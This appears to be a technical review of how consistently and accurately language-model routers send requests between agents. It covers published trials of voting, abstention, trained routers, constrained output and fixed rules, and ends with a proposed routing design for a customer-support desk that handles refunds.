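Companies' own figures vary widely, partly because they count different things as errors. In August 2026, the delivery and ride-hailing company Grab reported that a model-based router in its assistant for account managers made an acceptable choice on 99.4% of 351 test prompts, or all but two. The test set is unrelated to IBM's, which is the same size. Grab accepted any safe route equivalent to the expected one, but counted it as an error if the router chose the wrong business area or missed a necessary handoff.

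Cleo (2026), which makes a money-management app, trained a small model as its router and reports about 94% accuracy on directly labelled messages and 92% on a broader set. It describes most errors on the broader set as defensible choices. In these cases, the conversation clearly belonged to one agent, but the user's latest message raised something that agent couldn't handle. Cleo usually responds by giving the agent more tools rather than changing the router. Microsoft raised routing accuracy for one corporate client from the 70% range to the high 80s by working on the errors that mattered most.

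Anthropic says the most common failures in tool use are choosing the wrong tool and passing incorrect parameters, especially when tools have similar names, such as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel". Salesforce argues that even 95% reliability is too low for a task such as an order return, and lets developers set the route in advance.

None of these operators reports how often a repeated request took the same route. Gupta and colleagues' ten-run test of Adobe's documentation assistant is a rare exception. Gillespie and Perry tested different selections of agents for most catalogue sizes, but these tests weren't repeats because each new selection changed the router's input.

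The IBM model made 20 errors in a single pass over 351 requests. It could have 20 requests that it always gets wrong, or 200 that it gets wrong one time in ten. A second pass would help tell these cases apart, because all 20 errors would recur in the first case and only about two in the second. The router used greedy decoding, so most of its errors probably would recur, although the service it ran on doesn't reproduce outputs exactly.

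Cleo already has most of what it needs to measure consistency on live traffic. It also sends each message to a second router, whose choice the user never sees, and records when the two disagree. Because the two routers are different models, a disagreement doesn't show that either one is inconsistent. But if a support desk used a second copy of its own router, with the same context and settings, every disagreement would be an inconsistency on a real ticket. With the earlier probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, the two copies would disagree on about a third of messages like "I was charged twice". The second copy's choices wouldn't be acted on, so the test wouldn't cause any extra refunds.

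## Trials of voting, abstention, trained routers and fixed rules

Voting and abstention both address random variation from sampling. Abstention means asking or escalating instead of acting automatically when the choice looks uncertain. Mehta compared them on the 200 HotpotQA questions, drawing three of each model's ten runs at random. For abstention, an answer counted only if all three runs agreed. Coverage is the share of questions that still received an answer.

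| Model | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, vote of three | Accuracy, all three agree | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting gained 0 to 2 percentage points. Abstention gained 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, at 54% to 62% coverage, but only about one point for Gemini. Extra votes didn't help much. With ten votes, Llama gained 4.4 points and Claude gained 2.0, while Gemini lost 0.4.

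Abstention improves accuracy but leaves many questions unanswered that the model would have got right. It cut Claude's wrong answers from about 19 per 100 questions to 8, but left 38 unanswered, about 27 of which a single run would have got right. A support desk using this method would pay for three runs of every ticket and still need staff to handle more than a third of the tickets. Mehta puts the cost of three runs at $0.03 to $0.15 per question. Requiring five matching runs instead of three raised accuracy by at most about two more points and lowered coverage by another 6 to 10 points.

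Neither method can detect a wrong answer that every run gives. Gemini passed the agreement test with a wrong answer on about 17% of all questions. It was consistently wrong on only 9% when Mehta judged consistency by its actions, so its runs must often have reached the same wrong answer through different actions.

Asking a model to rate its own confidence takes less compute than comparing its answers across several runs, but it worked badly. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, consistency between runs identified the one it got right 65% to 74% of the time for three models. The models' confidence ratings did so 48% to 55% of the time, about as well as guessing.

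### What three matching runs prove

Mehta's gains are averages over many questions, and three matching runs are much weaker evidence about any single request. If the router is equally likely to pick billing or refunds, three runs agree 25% of the time by chance (2 × 0.5³), and half of those agreements are on the wrong agent. The table shows the outcomes for a message that should go to billing when the router has only these two candidates.

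| Probability of billing | Probability of refunds | Three runs agree | Agreed routes that are wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 52% | 2% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 28% | 77% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

Abstention works well in the first row and has no effect in the last. It blocks most tickets in the second and third rows, but the router often misroutes the rest.

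Mehta's margin of error for this kind of agreement has a gap in its proof. If the most common answer makes up a share ŝ of k runs, the probability of the model's most likely answer should be at least ŝ − ε, with confidence 1 − δ, where

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2k))

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how likely an observed share is to stray far from the true probability. It applies the inequality to an answer fixed in advance, but the agreement score is for the winning answer, which isn't known until the runs finish. The proof therefore doesn't account for the chance that an unlikely answer wins by luck.

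A standard correction allows for luck in any of m candidates by replacing ln(2/δ) with ln(m/δ). This leaves the margin unchanged for two candidates. With 20 runs at 95% confidence, it raises the margin from 0.30 to 0.32 for three candidates and to 0.44 for 110. The gap in the proof therefore matters little for the support desk but more for a large catalogue. With three runs, even Mehta's uncorrected margin is so wide that full agreement guarantees only that the most likely answer has a probability of at least 0.22.

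### Sampling one decision instead of the whole run

Mehta repeated entire runs, including every search. A system could instead sample the router's choice several times from the same context and let only the winning agent act. A software agent in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) uses both kinds of repetition. At each step it samples 16 actions from the same history and carries out one. It also makes four separate attempts at each task, which can take different paths through the code.

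Sampling a single decision several times takes less computation than repeating the whole run, because the agents do their work only once. It also keeps an odd choice out of the history. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) tested this in a simulation of travellers' daily choices, which asked a language model the same question ten times for each type of traveller each day and followed the majority. Without the vote, the broad pattern stayed much the same, but the results became visibly more scattered because one day's odd answer influenced later days.

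However, samples from one context share any mistake in that context. If the billing agent has wrongly reported two subscriptions, all the samples rely on that report, whereas a new run might produce a correct one. Sampling the decision therefore reduces only the router's own randomness. Mehta's results come from whole runs, so they don't show how well sampling only the decision would work, and no trial appears to have compared the two methods for a router.

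### A small router trained on search results

Training addresses a different cause of routing errors: a router may lack information about what its candidates are good at. Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers*, trained a model with only 0.6 billion parameters to choose among 11 search agents for fields such as finance, patents and genomics. The model also writes keywords and a date range for the search.

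The router's training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to copy larger models' choices on 56,000 queries. In reinforcement learning, it made its own choices on 11,000 queries and received a reward for each. The larger part of the reward depended on whether the choice suited the query, and the rest on how relevant and trustworthy the retrieved results were. Scoring the results lets the router learn that an agent with a suitable description may still return poor results. For a query about the structure of a particular protein, two untrained models chose the genomics agent, while the trained router chose the academic one, which covers the right literature.

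After the first stage of training, the model chose exactly the expected set of agents for 89.4% of queries. An untrained copy did so for 44% of a separate set of 100 queries. The fully trained router took an average of 0.12 seconds per decision, compared with 0.68 for Amazon's Nova Lite and 2.46 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

It also scored 0.77 for the quality of the search results, compared with 0.59 for Nova Lite and 0.55 for Haiku. The measure, NDCG@10, is higher when the most relevant results are listed first. But Kondapalli and colleagues divided each score by the highest score the same ten results could get in any order, so ten barely relevant results would score a perfect 1, the same as ten excellent ones. A search scored zero only if it found nothing relevant.

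The three routers had similar median scores, between 0.93 and 0.96, so the gap in the averages may come mostly from searches that found nothing relevant. Wrong dates could explain some of those failures. In one example, Haiku turned "2024" into a range from April 2025 to April 2026. The score is evidence that the router produces better searches overall, but it doesn't measure the choice of agent separately.

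It also does not measure repeatability. Kondapalli and colleagues call the trained router more consistent because its scores varied less from one query to another, but such a router could still send the same query to different agents on different runs. The desk would have to test repeatability separately. Adding a fourth agent would probably mean retraining the router.

### A router with a memory of earlier runs

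Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience*, describe BoundaryRouter, a system that requires no training. It decides whether a plain language model can answer a question or a slower agent with tools should handle it. The researchers first gave 87 questions to both and stored the answers and response times, without marking which answers were right. For each new question, the system retrieves the most similar stored cases, and a language model compares them using fixed criteria before choosing between the plain model and the agent.

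On new questions, the combined system was 77% accurate and took 92 seconds on average. The plain model was 64% accurate and took 5 seconds, while the agent was 87% accurate and took 232 seconds. With the memory, the system was much faster than the agent but less accurate.

The researchers also scored 14 models as the router inside BoundaryRouter, on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.83 on the original questions, 0.81 on reworded versions and 0.61 on new ones. The first two scores are inflated because the memory contains the same 87 original questions. The small drop after rewording suggests that GPT-5's choices don't depend much on phrasing, but a score for correct choices can stay level while individual routes change. *When is Routing Meaningful?* measures this more directly by comparing the routes.

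Wang and colleagues didn't test repeated runs, but their paper reports BoundaryRouter's scores for Claude Sonnet 4 twice, once in the comparison of 14 models and once in a comparison of methods. The scores are 0.68 and 0.73 on the original questions, and 0.47 and 0.56 on the new ones. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the figures come from separate runs, repeating the test changed the score by almost as much as switching to a different model would.

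### Training for repeatability

Developers can also reward consistency itself. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, did this with agents that call tools, so the evidence is indirect for routers. They start two runs from the same point and compare the actions at each step. A language-comparison model rates each pair of actions as equivalent (0), partly overlapping or unclear (0.5), or contradictory (1). The divergence is the expected value of

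Σₜ γᵗ d(aₜ, a′ₜ)

where d is the rating for step t, counting from zero, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Suppose γ is 0.9, one run sends a ticket to billing and the other to refunds, their next actions partly overlap, and the rest are equivalent. The divergence is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45.

A small network learns to predict this number from the conversation so far, and training rewards the agent for keeping it low. Variation in a performance score between runs fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 30.9% on τ²-bench and 50.5% on ToolSandbox. The agents' final progress on their tasks improved in all eight.

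Abichandani and colleagues measured variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a higher mean lowers this measure even if the spread stays the same. For example, if the mean score rises from 50 to 60 and the standard deviation stays at 10, the measure falls by 17%. Some of the reported gain may therefore reflect better performance rather than more repeatable behaviour. The reward also doesn't depend on correctness, so developers need a separate check on accuracy. An agent that always sent double charges to refunds would earn the full reward for that step even if that was the wrong choice.

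### Constrained output

Constrained output is a simpler remedy for replies that name no valid candidate. The decoder blocks every token that can't lead to a name on the list, so the system no longer needs a retry or a default queue for misspelled or invented names. This removes one source of variation, but the choice between valid names can still vary. For example, if a router gives billing a 50% probability, refunds 30% and various invalid names 20%, and each name is a single token, blocking the invalid names changes the probabilities to 62.5% for billing and 37.5% for refunds. Two runs would still disagree 47% of the time.

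Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy (2026), in *CypherMAS*, tested a related restriction on messages between agents by comparing agents that wrote freely with agents that filled in fixed fields for the type of request, its owner and its content. Each agent holds an encrypted message that only one other agent can decode. The agent must pass this message along a network of neighbours and get the decoded text back. Every agent knows the network and who holds its key, so there is always a known correct neighbour to send to.

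The fixed fields did not consistently help. With 25 agents in a chain, Qwen3.8-27B completed 55% of the exchanges with fixed fields and 96% with free text. In a different network, Gemma 4 31B completed 100% with fixed fields and 83% without them. Each figure is an average of only three runs. Fixed fields also did not ensure that messages went to the right agent. The share sent the wrong way along the chain ranged from none for one model to 40% for the smallest.

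Two systems that choose from the same list of valid options can also disagree most of the time. *NIOCIS* (2026) trained small classifiers to predict which step a company's deployed agents would take next, choosing from the steps allowed at that point. The classifiers matched the agents' choice 32.8% of the time overall, and 35.6% of the time when that choice was on the list.

### Fixed rules and workflows

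Ordinary code can make the routing decision instead of a model. A rule that sends every message containing "charged twice" to billing makes the same choice every time, and a developer can test it like any other code. But it misses wordings its author didn't think of, such as "you took my money two times". A fixed workflow, such as billing first and refunds second, is just as repeatable, but it has no step for a customer whose bank has already reversed one of the charges. A hybrid of rules and a model also makes the rules' mistakes if the rules take priority, as IBM's test showed.

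Bernstein's *ADR-006* (2026), a design record for a system that coordinates coding agents, explains why the system uses code to assign tasks, track their progress and decide on retries. It rejects a language model in that role mainly because a manager model in an earlier project regularly stopped assigning work and left the other agents idle. It adds that a model's scheduling mistakes are hard to reproduce and that every decision the model makes uses tokens.

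The record explains a designer's choice rather than reporting a trial. It gives no failure rates for either approach, and one bad manager doesn't show that all models would fail in the same way. It does list the drawbacks of using code. The scheduler can't interpret an ambiguous task or revise a plan that turns out to be wrong, so someone must clarify tasks before they enter the queue. Bernstein can also use a model to divide a goal into tasks. If it does, two runs may start with different plans, and the scheduler will follow each plan exactly.

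Code can also stop a model that repeats itself. In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), a model picked the right tool in all 200 one-off tests, each with two to four tools and the option of choosing none. But in 159 of 334 longer tasks, it took the same action in the same situation at least three times, and 135 of those 159 tasks failed. The loops may be a symptom of hard tasks as well as a cause of failure. A program can count repeated steps and, after the third identical call to billing, send the ticket to staff.

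### Learned sequences as a middle course

In *AutoTool*, Jia and Li (2026) combine a model with rules that the system learns from its own history. They noticed that agents often call tools in predictable sequences. In a simulated science laboratory, the agent looked around after 88.7% of its moves to a new place. AutoTool records which tools follow one another, and when a pattern looks strong enough, it makes the next call without running the model.

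The score for each possible next tool combines how often it followed the last two calls with how well its description fits the agent's current reasoning. The frequency part is

(w / W) × (1 − 1.1^(−W))

where W is the weight of all recorded continuations and w is the weight of those that lead to this tool. The second factor keeps the score low when there is little history. Suppose refunds followed a certain pair of calls in 18 of 20 cases. Its frequency score is 0.77. If the desk had seen only two cases and both led to refunds, the score would be 0.17. AutoTool skips the model when the combined score exceeds 0.1, which is a low bar, so two other limits matter more. It may skip the model for at most 30% of steps, and never twice in a row.

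Across three benchmarks and two kinds of agent, this reduced calls to the model by about 15% to 25%. Task progress fell slightly in four of the six comparisons. The one large gain, from 39% to 53% on household tasks, came with a recovery procedure that the original agent lacked, and Jia and Li attribute much of the improvement to that procedure.

AutoTool can fail when it follows the usual sequence of actions in a task that calls for a different one. In one task, the agent went to a sink, and AutoTool tried to open it because the agent usually opens a container after going to it. In another, AutoTool tried to put a CD in a drawer when the goal was to put it in a safe. Similarly, a support desk that usually issues a refund after a billing check could refund a customer who only wanted an explanation.

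Jia and Li designed AutoTool to save money and didn't test whether repeated runs match. AutoTool updates its records after each step, so the same request can take a different path later. It also sometimes picks a value at random when several could fill a field. Freezing the records and removing the random choice would make the learned steps repeat exactly in the same situation, but AutoTool would then stop adapting.

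### ORCH and its large gains

*ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) uses language models in a fixed procedure. One model splits a question into three parts, three models each analyse one part, and a final model reads the analyses and answers. All the models run at temperature zero. On grade-school maths problems, ORCH scored 94%, while the same three models working alone scored between 28% and 44%, and a vote among them scored 40%.

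Most of that gap probably comes from the longer written analysis rather than the coordination. ORCH asked each model for about 500 words of analysis and took 11 seconds per problem. The single models replied in about a second, which leaves little time for written working. Models solve maths problems much better when they work through the steps, so a fair comparison would have let one model write an analysis of the same length. ORCH also cost about three times as much as the vote. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, its lead over the best single model was only 4.6 points and not statistically significant.

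ORCH has an optional routing layer that uses each model's past accuracy, speed and cost to choose which model splits the question and which writes the final answer. This raised accuracy by 0.7 points on MMLU and 2.0 on a harder version, but neither gain was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.71 on MMLU). The layer also requires feedback on whether earlier answers were right, which a live support desk may not have for days.

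Zhou and Chan say that ORCH's fixed procedure improves stability across runs, but they report no test in which ORCH repeats the same questions with the same settings. The procedure keeps the steps in the same order, but the models may still write something different at each step. The single-model baselines offer some evidence of this. When Zhou and Chan ran them again for a later experiment, on the same 300 MMLU questions at temperature zero, xAI's Grok-2 scored 75.0% instead of 76.7%, a difference of five questions. They acknowledge that hosted models can drift.

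### Stored routes, clarifying questions and confirmation

A system can store a routing decision and reuse it instead of deciding again. *NIOCIS* points out that agents repeatedly make the same decision about the same tool in the same situation. The support desk could save each ticket's route and reuse it after a timeout, which would remove every cause of variation for that ticket. Reusing routes for new tickets with similar wording is riskier, because similar messages can need different responses, such as "I was charged twice" and "I was charged twice, but you've already refunded me". Storing a route also preserves any mistake in it, and the route becomes out of date when an agent's duties change. No trial appears to have measured how often stored routes help or harm a router.

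If a customer has written only "Something's wrong with my account", a clarifying question such as "Is this about a payment or the app?" can supply the missing detail, but voting can't. Yagubyan found that vague tasks produced less consistent tool calls, which supports asking, but didn't test whether asking solves the problem. Each question delays the reply, and some customers may not answer. The longer conversation can also cause trouble, so the program should restate the customer's answers in a fresh prompt. Trials would need to measure how many tickets reach the right agent after a question and how many customers give up.

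Requiring confirmation before an irreversible action limits the damage from a wrong route, but doesn't make routing more consistent. The confirmation has to come from someone with a reason to notice the error. A customer who is about to receive an undeserved refund may well click "yes", so the desk should check the payment record or ask a member of staff. Staff who approve hundreds of correct refunds may stop looking closely, a risk the desk can reduce by sending them only large or unusual ones. No trial here compares wrong refunds with and without a confirmation step.

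### A design for the support desk

The desk can combine these remedies so that the router's mistakes cost little. Its billing and technical agents can only read records and draft replies, and only the refunds agent can move money. A new ticket goes through six steps:

1. The program checks whether the ticket already has a stored route. If so, it reuses that route.
2. The program leaves refunds off the list of candidates, because billing hasn't yet confirmed a duplicate charge.
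3. The router writes one of four labels: billing, technical, both or unclear. Constrained output blocks anything else, and the router uses greedy decoding.
4. If the label is "unclear", the program asks the customer one question and calls the router again with the answer. If the label is still "unclear", the ticket goes to staff.
5. The chosen agents investigate. Billing reports the reference number, amount and status of each charge in fixed fields.
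6. The program compares those fields with the payment system. It calls the refunds agent only if both charges have settled, belong to the same order and have no earlier refund. Staff approve any amount above a set limit.

The message "I was charged twice and now the app won't open" can now go to both billing and technical support. If a small change in the prompt makes the router choose only billing, the customer may wait longer for help with the app, but no money moves. For "I was charged twice", taking refunds off the list raises billing's probability from 80% to 94%, if the ratio between billing and technical support stays the same. The new labels could change these figures, so the desk would have to measure them.

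This design doesn't use voting because the router writes only a label with greedy decoding, so repeated runs would use more compute without changing the label. If tests show that the router is more accurate when it reasons first, the desk could sample the decision three times and follow the majority. The desk wouldn't need to abstain when the samples split between billing and technical support, since either agent can start work and pass the ticket on.

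A timeout could lead the program to request the same refund twice. To prevent a double payment, the program gives each refund a reference built from the number of the duplicate charge, and the payment system rejects any reference it has already processed, however many times the router or the refunds agent runs.

The design can still fail if the billing agent misses a charge or the router always misroutes a certain kind of message. To find these errors, staff could label 200 recent tickets each month without seeing the router's choices, and the desk could run the router five times on each ticket's saved context with the agents switched off. Different results across the five runs would show that the router is inconsistent on that ticket. If all five runs choose the same route but staff chose another, that would point to a consistent error.
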